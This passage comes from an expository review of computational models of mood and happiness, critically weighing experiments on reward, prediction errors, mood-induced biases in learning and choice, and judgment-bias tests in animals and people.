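With these weights, the rearranged formula is 15R − 9EV. A pure reward model would require 15R and a pure prediction-error model would require 15R − 15EV, so the result is about 60 percent of the way from reward to prediction error. The first gamble in the table raises happiness by 3 points on average over wins and losses, even though its prediction errors average zero. In this equation, happiness therefore depends on the level of reward as well as on whether the reward was better than expected.

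In the ordinary game, every gamble ends with a visible result, so an analyst can estimate only the net effect of expectations. Rutledge and colleagues separated the two parts of this effect by hiding the results of half the gambles from 21 players. A gamble with a high expected value made these players happier even if they never learned how it turned out. When they did see the result, they were less happy with it if the expected value had been high.

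Rutledge and colleagues illustrate this with an airline that announces a 50 percent chance of a six-hour delay and otherwise no delay. Passengers expect a three-hour delay on average, so a final delay of one hour is two hours better than expected. If the weights are in the same proportion as in the replication, the warning lowers happiness by 18 points and the good surprise raises it by 30, so the passengers end up happier than if nothing had happened. The researchers concede that such announcements might have other drawbacks for the airline.

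But finding equal weights would not rule out prediction errors, because the offer of a gamble can itself be a surprise. Suppose a player expects a typical round to be worth nothing. Being offered the gamble between €0 and €1 produces a prediction error of +€0.50, and winning it produces another +€0.50. The errors add up to €1, the size of the prize, so if both affected happiness equally, only rewards would seem to matter. Surprise at the offer may also explain why a certain euro, which brings no surprise when it arrives, was worth 14 points in the replication, nearly as much as a euro of prediction error.

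### Winning or the size of the prize

The players in these experiments knew the odds, so they had nothing to learn from past results. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, gave 75 people a game in which learning helped. In each round, players bet on one of two cars in a race. The screen showed how many points each car would earn them if it won, and these amounts changed at random, but players had to work out from experience which car was more likely to win. In a stable version, one car won 80 percent of the races throughout. In a volatile version, the better car changed every 20 rounds.

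This design separates two kinds of prediction error. Suppose a player thinks a car has an 80 percent chance of winning, and it wins. The error about the probability is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. The error about the reward is 2 points if the prize was 10 and 10 points if it was 50. Only the error about the probability helps the player predict the next race.

Errors about probability explained happiness better than errors about reward did. They accounted for 50 percent of the variation in ratings versus 38 percent in the stable version, and 44 percent versus 39 percent in the volatile version. The size of the prize influenced players' choices much more clearly than their happiness. When the less likely car had the higher expected value, they usually bet on it.

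Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness depends on what people need to learn. A simpler possibility is that people like winning and dislike losing, whatever the stakes. In the stable version, average happiness was 64 after a win and 35 after a loss. A model that used only recent wins and losses explained 57 percent of the variation in the stable version and 63 percent in the volatile version, compared with 58 and 62 percent for a model that used estimated probabilities and probability errors.

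These models are hard to separate because the probability of winning enters the happiness equation twice, and its two effects partly cancel. In the stable version, the weights were 1.32 for the probability error and 0.74 for the probability itself, in units of each person's usual variation in happiness. Expecting a certain win therefore had a net effect of 0.74 − 1.32 = −0.58, less than half the size of the effect of winning. In the volatile version, the net effect was only 0.94 − 1.14 = −0.20. Blain and Rutledge also checked whether players' probability estimates explained anything that the tally of wins and losses did not. They found a very weak negative correlation in the stable version (−0.06) and none in the volatile one.

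Another result counts against a close link between mood and learning. Players learned about three times as fast in the volatile version as in the stable one, with average learning rates of 0.47 and 0.16. If mood summarized the past in the way most useful for learning, the effect of old races on mood should also have faded faster in the volatile version. But the forgetting factor stayed about the same, at 0.59 in the stable version and 0.63 in the volatile one. People who had a high factor in one version tended to have a high factor in the other, so the factor may be a personal trait.

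Players were also about five points happier in the stable version. The theory that mood reflects expected precision predicts this, since the stable version was more predictable. But players also won more often there, so every theory in which rewards improve mood predicts it too.

### Early events and the passage of time

*The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* provides the evidence that early events can matter more than recent ones. The researchers compared their model, in which mood adds up expectations based on all previous outcomes, with the original happiness equation, in which the expected value depends only on the current gamble. They fitted both models to a player's earlier ratings and used each to predict the next rating.

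Sixty adults played a game with random surprises. Another 89 played one with a block of mostly good surprises, then a block of mostly bad ones, then another mostly good one. A third game, played by 80 adults, had the same blocks but adjusted the size of the surprises after each rating to push the player's mood as high or as low as possible. Seventy-two adolescents, 43 of them diagnosed with depression, played the third game in a scanner.

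The new model predicted mood ratings better than the original equation in every group. Its median squared error was about 4 percent lower in the random game, 9 percent lower in the game with fixed blocks, and 14 percent lower in both groups who played the adaptive game. The advantage was small where surprises were random, as in the 2014 experiment. In the game with fixed blocks, most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers added to the original equation a learned estimate of how often the player had been winning.

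The new model's better predictions do not establish that early events outweigh recent ones, because the model also contains prediction errors, which give most weight to the latest outcomes. By the same algebra as before, if expectations and errors have equal weight, the expectations cancel out and only recent outcomes are left. Early outcomes have extra influence only to the extent that the expectation weight exceeds the error weight. The researchers found that it did, but whether early outcomes outweigh recent ones depends on the size of the difference. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, for example, the first outcome would have more influence than the latest one in the tenth round only if the expectation weight were about twice the error weight. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot simply conclude that early events matter more.

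The larger expectation weight still matters because it reverses the sign of the 2014 result. In this model, a history of good outcomes raises mood, as it would if mood reflected the level of reward. But the 2014 model defines expectation as the midpoint of the gamble on the screen, while this one defines it as the player's average outcome so far. A high expectation for one gamble could make its result disappointing even while a good record keeps the player cheerful.

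Mood ratings also tend to fall over time during rest and simple tasks. In *A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks*, Jangraw, Keren and colleagues (2023) asked people to stare at a cross on a screen and rate their mood every so often. In the first group of 40, mood fell by 22 percent of the scale in just under ten minutes. They found a decline in most of their experiments, which involved 28,482 people in 19 groups. Across 886 people who began with rest or a simple task online, mood fell by an average of 13.8 percent of the scale after 7.3 minutes.

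Jangraw and colleagues tested several mundane explanations for the decline in mood over time. Mood fell just as fast when they asked for ratings less often, made each rating equally easy to give, or told people to expect a longer wait. It also fell during a simple button-pressing task and during a gambling game in which the good and bad surprises canceled out. Mood fell more slowly in a phone game, by about 0.9 percent of the scale per minute instead of 1.9. It did not fall in 450 people who could do whatever they liked for seven minutes, even though the activities they reported most often were thinking, reading the news and standing up.

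The happiness equation can't produce this decline, because when nothing happens its sums fade to zero and happiness returns to the baseline rather than continuing to fall. An average-reward model does better, because each minute without a reward is worse than the person's usual minute and lowers the estimate. But that model doesn't by itself explain why people who were free to stand around thinking did not become unhappier. Jangraw and colleagues suggest that being stuck with one activity is unpleasant because it rules out others. This resembles the idea behind integrated Advantage, that mood depends on how an action compares with its alternatives.

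The decline also makes one of the original findings harder to interpret. Rutledge and colleagues' players did not become happier as their money grew, but their winnings might have raised their mood while time in the task lowered it. Comparisons between players are less affected by this problem because everyone spent a similar time in the scanner. In those comparisons, total earnings did not explain the final rating once the model accounted for the last ten rounds. Adding a steady decline to a model of mood reduced its squared error on later ratings in the phone game by about 3 percent, a small but reliable improvement.

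### Brain activity

Rutledge and colleagues used brain scans to look for the source of the ratings, focusing on the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives signals from dopamine neurons. When players saw their options and results, activity there was higher before they reported greater happiness. Like happiness, it also rose with guaranteed rewards, expected values and prediction errors. When the researchers split the prediction error into its parts, activity at the moment of the outcome increased with the reward and decreased with the expected value, as expected of a prediction error signal.

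But a mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable carries the effect of another on a third, found no significant evidence that striatal activity explained the link between events and happiness. The gambles may have affected striatal activity and happiness ratings separately. Rutledge and colleagues suspect they found no mediation because players had nothing to learn, and predict that it will appear in games where people learn from their errors.

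When the happiness question appeared, activity in the right anterior insula was related to the answer, but activity in the striatum no longer was. Other research connects the right anterior insula with awareness of the body and of emotion. The striatum may therefore register the events that change happiness, while the insula may have more to do with noticing or reporting the result.

Drug studies also suggest that dopamine affects reactions to events more than overall mood. Rutledge and colleagues cite an experiment in which a drug that boosts dopamine left the mood of healthy volunteers unchanged. Blain and Rutledge describe a later experiment in which boosting dopamine made small wins in a gambling game raise happiness about as much as larger ones.

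*The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* found links to other regions in scans of adolescents. Those whose ratings depended more on expectations had more activity in the anterior cingulate and ventromedial prefrontal cortex before they gave a rating. Because this finding compares 56 people with one another, it does not show that these regions add up expectations from one round to the next.

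### Three tasks, played twice

The most thorough test of the equations came in August 2026. Carrillo and colleagues gave mood-changing tasks to 163 healthy volunteers in Paris and repeated the tasks two weeks later to see whether each person's fitted parameters stayed the same.

In the lottery, 54 people played 150 rounds of a game much like the one from 2014. In the quiz, 109 people answered general-knowledge questions. Runs of easy questions alternated with runs of hard ones, and during the easy runs the computer accepted half of the wrong answers as correct. In the third task, 138 people chose the next item in a series of shapes. Each puzzle had three defensible answers, so the experimenters could decide beforehand when a player would be right or wrong without the player noticing. Most volunteers did two of the tasks. After every result, the volunteers made an unrelated choice involving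 effort, delay or risk, then rated their mood from bad to good.

Good results improved mood slightly in all three tasks. The average correlation between mood and the last three results was 0.08 in the lottery, 0.21 in the quiz and 0.24 in the puzzles. People may react more strongly to outcomes they think they control.

Carrillo and colleagues then fitted six models to the ratings. The model that clearly fit best used outcomes and a mood bias but left out expected value, so only the reward term in the rearranged equation mattered. The same model fit best in all three tasks, including the lottery, where the players knew the odds.

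However, the winning model was often of little use for individuals. The researchers compared it with a model in which mood rises or falls steadily over time, and the table shows the share of people for whom the winning model was better. It also shows the correlations between the two sessions for the parameters and for each person's average rating.

| | Lottery | Quiz | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
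| People for whom the model beat steady drift | 54.1% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Stability of outcome weight | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Stability of baseline mood | Not significant | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Stability of forgetting factor | Not significant | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Stability of mood bias | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Stability of average rating | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

These percentages leave out people whose ratings hardly changed, who made up almost a third of the lottery players. Only about 20 of the original 54 had ratings that varied enough to analyze and that the model fitted better than a steady drift did.

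The outcome weight was fairly stable in all three tasks, and baseline mood was fairly stable in two. Giving half of the puzzle players a different sequence of results in the second session did not significantly reduce the stability of either parameter, so both seem to reflect the person more than the particular results. But the parameters were no more stable than simple statistics such as a person's average rating, so a clinic that wanted only a reliable measure of someone's mood would gain little from fitting the model.

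The mood bias did worst, which matters because the momentum model depends on it. Its average was indistinguishable from zero. It varied widely between people, but these differences may not be real: in simulations with as much noise as the actual ratings, the correlation between the true and fitted bias was below 0.40. A strong bias is easy to confuse with a high forgetting factor because both make the effects of an event last longer.

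The best model included a mood-bias parameter, even though the parameter averaged zero and nobody could measure it well. It may have helped because a mood bias makes each rating depend on the previous one. People would produce the same dependence if they moved the cursor only slightly from its last position, without perceiving any outcome differently.

Carrillo and colleagues say they have no robust explanation for why they found no effect of expectations. In the quiz and puzzles, they had only rough estimates of what people expected, based on other people's scores or the player's own confidence. That problem does not apply to the lottery, but relatively few people played it. They think the most likely reason is that players made an unrelated choice after each result and before rating their mood, which may have stopped them from treating the rating as a judgment of the result. Rating mood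 in every round may also have made players focus on the latest round.

The finding counts against the claim that happiness depends only on how a result compares with the odds. It is weaker evidence against prediction errors in general, because the errors at the offer and at the outcome can add up to the reward. Players might still have compared each reward with the average for the session. Testing this would require making the whole game more generous for a long stretch and seeing whether mood eventually returns to its earlier level.

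### From minutes to moods

It is doubtful that any of these ratings measure mood, because most of what the equations explain fades quickly, and feelings that brief are closer to emotions than to moods. With a forgetting factor of 0.61, half the effect of a win is gone after one and a half rounds, or well under a minute. At 0.81, it takes a little over three rounds. *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward* used a similar equation with rewards alone and found an average factor of 0.40, at which more than half the effect is gone by the next round.

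Rutledge and colleagues asked about happiness in general, without mentioning the game, so players could report how they felt overall. But someone who has just lost £2 and has little else to think about may well rate the gamble instead. Carrillo and colleagues added unrelated choices to weaken this link between the gamble and the rating. They did not test the same lottery without those choices, so the weak correlations could also come from other changes in the design. Inserting the choices into a randomly selected half of the rounds would show how much of the effect of a win outlasts a brief distraction.

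The baseline w₀ looks more like a mood. It does not refer to any event, and in two of Carrillo and colleagues' three tasks it was still similar two weeks later. It also tends to be lower in people with more symptoms of depression. But the happiness equation treats the baseline as a constant and does not explain its origin. A theory of mood as accumulated reward or prediction error would have to explain how the baseline changes, and a session of about an hour is too short to show that.

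## Experiments on how mood alters learning and choice

Experimenters change a person's mood with an event unrelated to the main task, such as a lottery draw or a run of hard quiz questions. They then test whether the change in mood affects what the person learns or chooses.

### Three ways a good mood could change a choice

In the momentum model, mood has its biasing effect when a reward arrives, so people in a good mood should overvalue whatever produced the reward, even after the mood has passed. A good mood could instead affect the choice itself, by making people give more weight to possible gains or less to possible losses. It could also make them more willing to accept any cost for a larger reward, as in MAGNETO.

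Suppose a bet offers an even chance of winning €4 or losing €2, so it is worth €1 on average. If a good mood makes gains count for 20 percent more, the bet seems worth €1.40. With ten times the stakes, the same mood raises the bet's apparent value from €10 to €14. If the mood instead added a fixed €0.40 to any bet, the larger bet would seem worth only €10.40. If it changed only how large rewards seem when they arrive, it would affect neither bet, because the person already knows the stakes and has received nothing yet.

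| Effect of a good mood | Where it should appear | Does it grow with the stakes? | Model it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards seem larger on arrival | Later choices between things learned about in different moods | Yes if mood multiplies the reward, no if it adds to it | Momentum |
| Gains count for more, or losses for less | Immediately, in choices with known gains and losses | Yes | The choice rule with altered stakes, although a more optimistic prior can produce the same choices |
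| Costs become more acceptable | Immediately, in any choice between a small free reward and a larger costly one | No | MAGNETO |

### The wheel of fortune

Eldar and Niv tested whether mood affects perceived reward. Their participants played three games, each with three new slot machines that paid 25 cents on 20, 40 or 60 percent of plays. Between the first two games, participants watched a wheel of fortune turn for 42 seconds. The researchers had rigged it so that half of the participants won $7 and half lost $7, and the losers did not get their money back.

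In a final test, players chose between machines from different games without seeing the results. The most informative choices were between two machines with the same odds, one from before the draw and one from after it. If a good mood makes a quarter seem worth more, winners should prefer the later machine and losers the earlier one.

On a scale from −5 to 5, mood rose by 0.38 among winners and fell by 0.97 among losers. But only players with high scores on the Hypomanic Personality Scale showed the predicted preferences. High scores on this questionnaire predict frequent good and bad moods and a higher risk of bipolar disorder. Players with low scores had no bias in either direction. The draw did not affect anyone's estimates of how often each machine paid. Eldar and Niv take this as a sign that mood changed how much a reward seemed worth rather than how many rewards people remembered.

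Brain scans of 25 players supported this interpretation. After the draw, the striatum's response to the quarters increased more in winners with higher questionnaire scores and decreased more in losers with higher scores. The response to the machines did not change in this way, so a general change in attention is an unlikely explanation.

### How far to trust the result

Eldar and Niv ran the experiment on two separate groups, and the choice result had a p-value of 0.05 in each. Based on the reported F statistics, both values were slightly above 0.05 before rounding. The two results are independent and in the same direction, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone, with a combined p-value of about 0.006 if the researchers chose the analysis in advance.

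However, the samples were small. After excluding eight people whose test choices were no better than guessing, the researchers had groups of 30 and 26, each of which they split into winners and losers. They had planned for samples in which correlations of +0.38 among winners and −0.38 among losers would just reach significance. If the true correlations were that large, such a study would miss them about half the time. Studies this small therefore tend to overestimate the effects they do find. Even in the combined sample, the fitted mood bias had a correlation of only 0.30 with the questionnaire, which accounts for 9 percent of the variance between people.

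Eldar and Niv also consider an explanation that does not involve mood. If each extra dollar is worth more to someone than the last, a quarter will be worth more to them after they have won $7. Economists usually find the opposite, and it is unclear why only people with unstable moods would value money this way. The idea is easy to test, because someone who does should prefer a 50% chance of winning $7 to a guaranteed $3.50. It would be worth testing because people prone to mania may well like gambles.

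Arousal is a less likely explanation. Players' pupils widened by about 4 percent after the draw, a sign of arousal, but the amount did not differ significantly between winners and losers. Arousal alone would not explain why their preferences moved in opposite directions.

People may simply come to like whatever they see while they are happy, in which case a good mood should increase the appeal of a machine that rarely pays as much as that of one that often does. If mood instead multiplies the perceived reward, as in Eldar and Niv's model, the increase should be three times as large for a machine that pays 60 percent of the time as for one that pays 20 percent.

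### An antidepressant and the same draw

In *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood*, 64 healthy volunteers took either a placebo or citalopram, a common antidepressant that acts on serotonin, for a week. Each volunteer won one wheel-of-fortune draw and lost another, on the first and last days, with £7 to £9 at stake. Before and after each draw, they learned which images usually paid 3p and which usually paid nothing.

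Overall, the volunteers preferred images they had learned about in the better mood. Citalopram strengthened this preference after a win (p = 0.02) but not after a loss. It did not improve mood directly, increase the immediate pleasure of winning, or change how well people learned. When the researchers fitted a model with separate biases for good and bad moods, only the good-mood bias was larger in the citalopram group. They could recover these biases accurately from simulated data, whereas Carrillo and colleagues could not recover the mood bias in their tasks. A large change in mood at a known moment probably makes the bias easier to measure.

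The drug group contributed much of the overall effect. In *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, Pulcu, Guinea and colleagues (2024) point out that the placebo group showed no clear positive bias when choosing between images with equal odds. This fits Eldar and Niv's finding that many people have little or no bias.

The result could help explain why antidepressants take weeks to work. If a drug makes rewards seem larger during good moods, those rewards should improve mood further, and the benefit should build up gradually. The volunteers' ratings support this only weakly. By the end of a session, the draw's effect on mood differed between the drug and placebo groups in the predicted direction (p = 0.02). But the groups did not differ significantly after wins alone or after losses alone, and the delayed difference was not significantly larger than the one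 immediately after the draw. The researchers advise caution about this finding. The study also included no depressed patients, and a week of treatment is usually too short to relieve depression.

Another result suggests that mood, or the excitement of the draw, can change preferences without changing perceived rewards. On the last day, some images from an earlier session reappeared before or after the draw with their outcomes hidden. The volunteers later preferred the images that had reappeared after the draw, whether they had won or lost. Because the outcomes were hidden, a bias in perceived reward could not have changed the images' value, and the researchers suggest that arousal increased it. The preference appeared after wins in the drug group and after losses in the placebo group, but these comparisons involved only about 16 people each.

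### Preferences a day later

If mood makes a reward seem larger, the inflated value should remain in memory after the mood has passed. Pulcu and colleagues tested this in two studies, with 45 and 74 people. On different days, participants won or lost a wheel-of-fortune draw and then learned which abstract shapes were most likely to pay 2p. At least 24 hours after the last learning session, they chose between shapes from all the sessions.

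The draws changed mood until the end of the learning session, but winning or losing did not significantly affect how often people picked the better shape. This is compatible with the momentum model. If a good mood makes every reward seem 20 percent larger, a shape that gives a reward 90 percent of the time seems to be worth 1.08 normal rewards, and one that gives a reward 10 percent of the time seems to be worth 0.12, so the better shape is still obvious. The bias should appear only when people compare shapes they learned about in different moods.

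When choosing between shapes, people tended to favor those they had learned about after a win over those learned about after a loss. In the first study, the p-value was 0.08 on the first day of testing and 0.01 on the second. In the second study, which had one day of testing, it was 0.047. People with more symptoms of depression did not differ in this bias, but few participants had severe symptoms.

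The bias was stronger for shapes that were often rewarded, as expected if mood multiplies perceived reward. This counts against the idea that happy people like whatever they see. But Pulcu and colleagues suggest another reason for the stronger bias, which is that people chose the better shapes more often during learning and so probably remembered them better. In the first study, the preference even reversed for shapes that were rarely rewarded, which larger perceived rewards can't explain.

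These experiments provide moderate evidence that a large win can raise how much people value things they learn about soon afterward. They provide weaker evidence for the momentum model, in which mood also builds up from many small surprises. The draw was worth 28 times an ordinary reward in Eldar and Niv's experiment and more than 230 times in the antidepressant study. Carrillo and colleagues found an average mood bias of zero in tasks without such draws, and they note that the effect has appeared mainly when experimenters added a single large outcome. Eldar and Niv acknowledge that testing the full feedback loop would require several mood-changing events in a row.

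### Weighing gains and losses

Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018), in *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, studied choices that involved no learning. Participants took a rigged quiz like the one Carrillo and colleagues later used. After each question, they decided whether to accept a challenge that involved squeezing a handgrip with just the right force. The screen showed how precise the squeeze had to be and how much they would gain if they succeeded or lose if they failed. They never saw whether they had succeeded, so the challenge itself could not affect their mood.

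Twenty-three people rated their mood during the experiment, and higher ratings were associated with accepting more challenges than the stakes and difficulty alone would predict. The researchers used these ratings to fit a model of how quiz results change mood. They then applied the model to another 23 people, who did the tasks in a brain scanner without rating their mood.

When the model predicted a better mood, activity before the next challenge was higher in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which responds to rewards, and lower in the anterior insula, which responds to pain and other unpleasant events. Higher prefrontal activity went with giving more weight to possible gains, and higher insula activity with giving more weight to possible losses. Cecchi, Vinckier and colleagues later used electrodes inside the brain in *Intracerebral mechanisms explaining the impact of incidental feedback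 on mood state* (2022). Heerema and colleagues summarize the two studies as showing that good and bad moods went with opposite activity in these regions.

Across all challenges, the acceptance rate differed by only about 4 percentage points between the lowest and highest moods. When the stakes and difficulty did not strongly favor either choice, the difference was about 15 points. A model in which mood changed the weights on gains and losses explained the choices better than one with a fixed bonus for accepting. Mood's effect on the weight of losses was clearer than its effect on the weight of gains, which was significant only in a test that limited the influence of one unusual participant.

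The choice rule implies that more weight on gains can be hard to distinguish from optimism about success. If mood is a prior, a good mood could make people accept more challenges because they expect to succeed. But when Vinckier and colleagues asked participants how confident they were about the next challenge, the quiz results had no detectable effect on their answers. The data also did not support a model in which mood changed how precise people thought their grip was. These results favor a change in weights over a change in expectations, although only 23 people gave confidence ratings.

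The quiz ratings also seemed to support the momentum model, but the researchers' method of filling in missing ratings could have produced this result. The best model of mood included a bias that made feedback seem better in a good mood, and this bias was positive on average (p = 0.01). Participants had rated their mood only about every third trial, and the researchers drew straight lines between ratings to estimate the rest. This makes neighboring values more alike, which can show up as a mood bias in a fitted model.

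Moningka and Mason cite this study alongside Eldar and Niv's as related work. The two results are compatible, but neither confirms the other. A person could see every reward accurately and still give too much weight to possible gains in the next choice.

### Accepting risk, delay and effort

Heerema and colleagues used a similar quiz to test whether a good mood makes people more willing to accept drawbacks in general. They tested 102 people twice, about two weeks apart. After each quiz answer, people chose between a small sum with no drawback and €30 that came with a risk of losing €10 instead, a delay of up to many months, stairs to climb, or text in a foreign language to copy. An algorithm adjusted the offers to keep each person nearly indifferent between the two options, because a small effect of mood would be easiest to detect there.

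In the good-mood periods, 76 percent of answers received positive feedback, compared with 22 percent in the bad-mood periods. People chose the costly option 5 percentage points more often in the good-mood periods, with about the same difference in both sessions. The difference ranged from 3 to 7 points across the four costs but did not vary significantly between them. Because the algorithm selected close decisions, mood probably has a smaller effect on most everyday choices.

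The researchers compared a model in which mood added a fixed bonus to the option with the larger reward with one in which mood changed the weight on money. The bonus explained the choices far better, and the choices involving delay show why. Suppose someone values €30 in nine months as much as €20 today. If a good mood makes money seem worth 10 percent more, both options seem worth €22 and they are still indifferent. But if the €30 requires climbing stairs that they would pay €10 to avoid, that option is now worth €33 − €10 = €23, compared with €22 for the small sum. A change in the weight on money should therefore affect choices about effort but have almost no effect on choices about delay. A bonus of €1 would favor the larger reward in both cases, which is closer to what people chose.

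This supports the part of MAGNETO in which mood affects choice. The momentum model predicts no such effect, because participants weren't learning from the outcomes of these choices. Mood as a prior doesn't readily predict it either, because the offers had explicit, unambiguous terms. According to the theory that explains vigor by average reward, a good mood should even make slow work like copying text less attractive, because time is worth more when rewards are plentiful. That theory could still be right if people don't treat success in a quiz as evidence about what their time is worth.

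The bonus may be less general than MAGNETO implies. People whose moods strongly affected their willingness to wait also tended to be more willing to make an effort when in a good mood. But how much mood affected their willingness to take risks was unrelated to its effect on waiting or effort. The immediate reaction to the last quiz answer also had a larger effect than the mood people had reported before it, which had only a small one.

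The choices in the main study had no real consequences, but a pilot study with 21 people used choices that did and found an effect of similar size. Another pilot, with 25 people, found no significant effect, but it measured mood differently and did not adjust the offers to each person.

The success of a fixed bonus conflicts with Vinckier and colleagues' result, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. In the handgrip task, people who declined a challenge still had to squeeze the grip for smaller stakes, so a bonus for effort would not have favored accepting. But MAGNETO's bonus also applies to risky options with larger rewards, so its effect should have appeared in that task too.

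Heerema and colleagues always offered the same €30 reward and possible €10 loss, so their experiment was a weak test of whether mood changes the weight people give to losses. They also did not fit a model in which mood made costs seem lighter, because it would have needed a separate parameter for each type of cost. An experiment that varied gains, losses and effort independently over wide ranges could compare these possibilities in the same people.

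### Happiness, sadness, anger and fear

In *How mood-related physiological states bias economic decisions*, Heerema had people imagine short scenes while listening to matching music, then make economic choices. Across four experiments with a total of 94 people, happiness made them more likely to accept risk, delay or effort for a larger reward, and sadness made them less likely to. The researchers also tracked bodily signs such as pupil size, sweating and facial muscle activity. A mood measure based on these signs also predicted choices, which makes it less likely that people were merely acting in line with how they said they felt.

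One of the journal's peer reviewers doubted the strength of the evidence because the individual experiments had only 18 to 36 participants, used different rules for excluding people, and had no publicly registered plan. The researchers replied that they had explored the question with the first 35 people and then confirmed the effect of mood with the other 59, but conceded that they probably should have registered the second stage. They also calculated that their study had a 99 percent chance of detecting the effect, but they based this figure on the effect they had already found, so it added little to the original result. The editor asked them to remove it. The reviewers were largely satisfied with the revised paper.

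Anger and fear had no detectable effect on choices. If that is correct, it is a problem for any model that represents mood only by its valence, because anger and fear are usually unpleasant and so should act like sadness. But the researchers tested them only in the exploratory stage, and the reviewer pointed out that the anger scenes and music were much less effective than the happy ones. All these states also lasted only about a minute, which makes them closer to emotions than to moods. A fair comparison would need anger as intense as the sadness, and enough participants to detect an effect of the same size.

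## Judgment-bias experiments analysed with the models

Experimenters who try to sadden people can ask them whether it worked, but they have to infer an animal's mood from its choices in a judgment-bias test. Several groups have fitted versions of the choice rule to data from such tests, partly to find out when that inference is reliable.

### From a choice back to a mood

If mood is a prior, a bad experience affects an animal's choices in three steps. The experience worsens the animal's mood, the worse mood lowers the probability the animal assigns to a good outcome, and the lower probability makes it more cautious about ambiguous cues. Even if each step worked four times out of five, independently of the others, all three would work only about half the time.

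Treatments that seem pleasant or unpleasant to researchers may not affect an animal's mood as expected. The animal may get used to a bare cage, or feel relief when the test takes it out of an unpleasant place. Mood may also change how much an animal wants food rather than how likely it thinks food is. And a lower prior probability of food will hardly affect the animal's choices if the in-between cues aren't ambiguous to it.

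These failures can hide a bad mood, but a test can also indicate one that isn't there, because animals sometimes choose cautiously for reasons unrelated to mood. Suppose a new type of cage has an even chance of putting rats in a bad mood, and a test detects a pessimistic shift 60 percent of the time when it does. If hunger, sluggishness or distraction produces the same shift in 30 percent of the cases where mood has not changed, a pessimistic result raises the probability of a bad mood only from 50 to 67 percent. If a better design cuts those false alarms to 5 percent, the same result raises it to 92 percent. Even then, whether expecting little amounts to feeling bad is a separate question.

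In tests like Harding's, an animal that holds still may be sluggish or distracted rather than pessimistic. Jones, Paul and colleagues (2017), in *Pavlovian influences on learning differ between rats and mice*, describe two other possibilities. The animal may have learned that in-between tones bring nothing, or a bad mood might directly strengthen freezing. Animals naturally tend to approach when they expect a reward and to freeze or withdraw when they expect punishment.

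One remedy is to train half of the animals on the opposite rule, so that they hold still to get food and move to avoid punishment. A treatment that only makes animals sluggish would then make this half look optimistic. Jones and colleagues tried to teach the two rules to 12 rats and 16 mice in a box with two compartments. All six rats on the usual rule learned it, but the six on the opposite rule had not learned to move away from a puff of air after 36 sessions. The mice could learn only the opposite rule, so neither species could be tested on both rules.

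Another remedy is to require an action either way, because an animal that has merely lost interest would then take neither. Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, trained 48 bumblebees to enter one chamber when a screen was blue and another when it was green. The correct chamber held a 50 percent sugar solution for one color and a 30 percent solution for the other, and the wrong chamber held only water. Before each test, the researchers imitated a predator's attack by shaking a third of the bees for a minute and trapping another third under a sponge for three seconds. When the screen showed a color between blue and green, the shaken and trapped bees were less likely than undisturbed ones to enter the high-reward chamber.

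In the signal detection model that Procenko and colleagues fitted, the difference came from a lower estimated probability of the high reward. This is good evidence that stress changed the bees' judgments, but the usual confound between beliefs and stakes remains. If a bee values the solutions in proportion to their sugar, it should enter the high-reward chamber whenever the chance of finding sugar there is above 30/80, or 37.5 percent. If stress made it indifferent to concentration, it should enter only when the chance is above 50 percent, so it would look more pessimistic even with the same beliefs. The experimenter also knew which bees had been stressed.

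### Changing the stakes

Iigaya, Jolivald and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Bias in Ambiguity Judgements*, tried to separate people's beliefs from the stakes. They flashed a striped patch, tilted by at most 1.4 degrees, on a screen for a quarter of a second. Pressing a risky key won money if the patch leaned one way and lost money if it leaned the other. Pressing a safe key neither won nor lost money. The possible win and loss each ranged from 0 to 100 pence, and both appeared before the patch.

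Forty-eight people took part. Half worked in a room with daffodils and pictures of flowers, and received a bag of sweets before they started. The other half worked in a bare room and got their sweets at the end. Neither group knew about the other room. In a first session of 70 trials, the win and the loss were always 50 pence. The main session had 250 trials with changing stakes, and in 70 percent of them the patch was so close to vertical that people in a pilot study had guessed its direction no better than chance.

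The rooms had little effect on reported mood. Ratings of how pleasant people felt did not differ between the rooms or change over time. People in the pleasant room became more activated as the experiment went on. Their negative feelings also faded slightly faster, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

The choices did not suggest that the bare-room group was more pessimistic either. In the first session, the only difference was in the opposite direction, with people in the pleasant room pressing the risky key less often when the patch leaned most clearly toward a win (p = 0.014). In the main session, the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they pressed it.

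Iigaya and colleagues then fitted a model in which the probability of pressing the risky key is

(1 − λ) × Φ[(s + δ)/σ + Φ⁻¹(α)] + λ/2, with α = R/(R + C × L)

Here s is the tilt of the patch toward the winning side, R and L are the amounts the person could win or lose, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The model has four fitted parameters:

- The noise, σ, is how much the perceived tilt varies around the true one.
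- The loss weight, C, is how much a penny lost counts relative to a penny won.
- The bias, δ, acts like a constant extra tilt. A negative value favors the safe key.
- The lapse rate, λ, is the share of trials on which the person presses a key at random.

In the main session, the fitted bias toward the safe key was stronger in the bare room (p = 0.008). But people there also gave losses less weight relative to wins (p = 0.018), which should have made them bolder. The paper's abstract and results section both report this difference between the rooms. However, the results section also states that losses counted for more than wins overall, citing a loss weight below 1, which by the paper's definition means the opposite.

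Iigaya and colleagues suggest that a mildly bad mood makes bad outcomes seem more likely but also makes available rewards more attractive, because they could improve the mood. But the two parameters are so hard to tell apart that the finding may be an artifact. The table shows how often four imaginary people would press the risky key for a perfectly vertical patch if they never lapsed.

| Possible win and loss | No bias, C = 1 | No bias, C = 1.5 | Safe bias of 0.25σ, C = 1 | Safe bias of 0.5σ, C = 0.67 |
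|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50p and 50p | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 90p and 10p | 90% | 86% | 85% | 84% |
| 10p and 90p | 10% | 7% | 6% | 6% |

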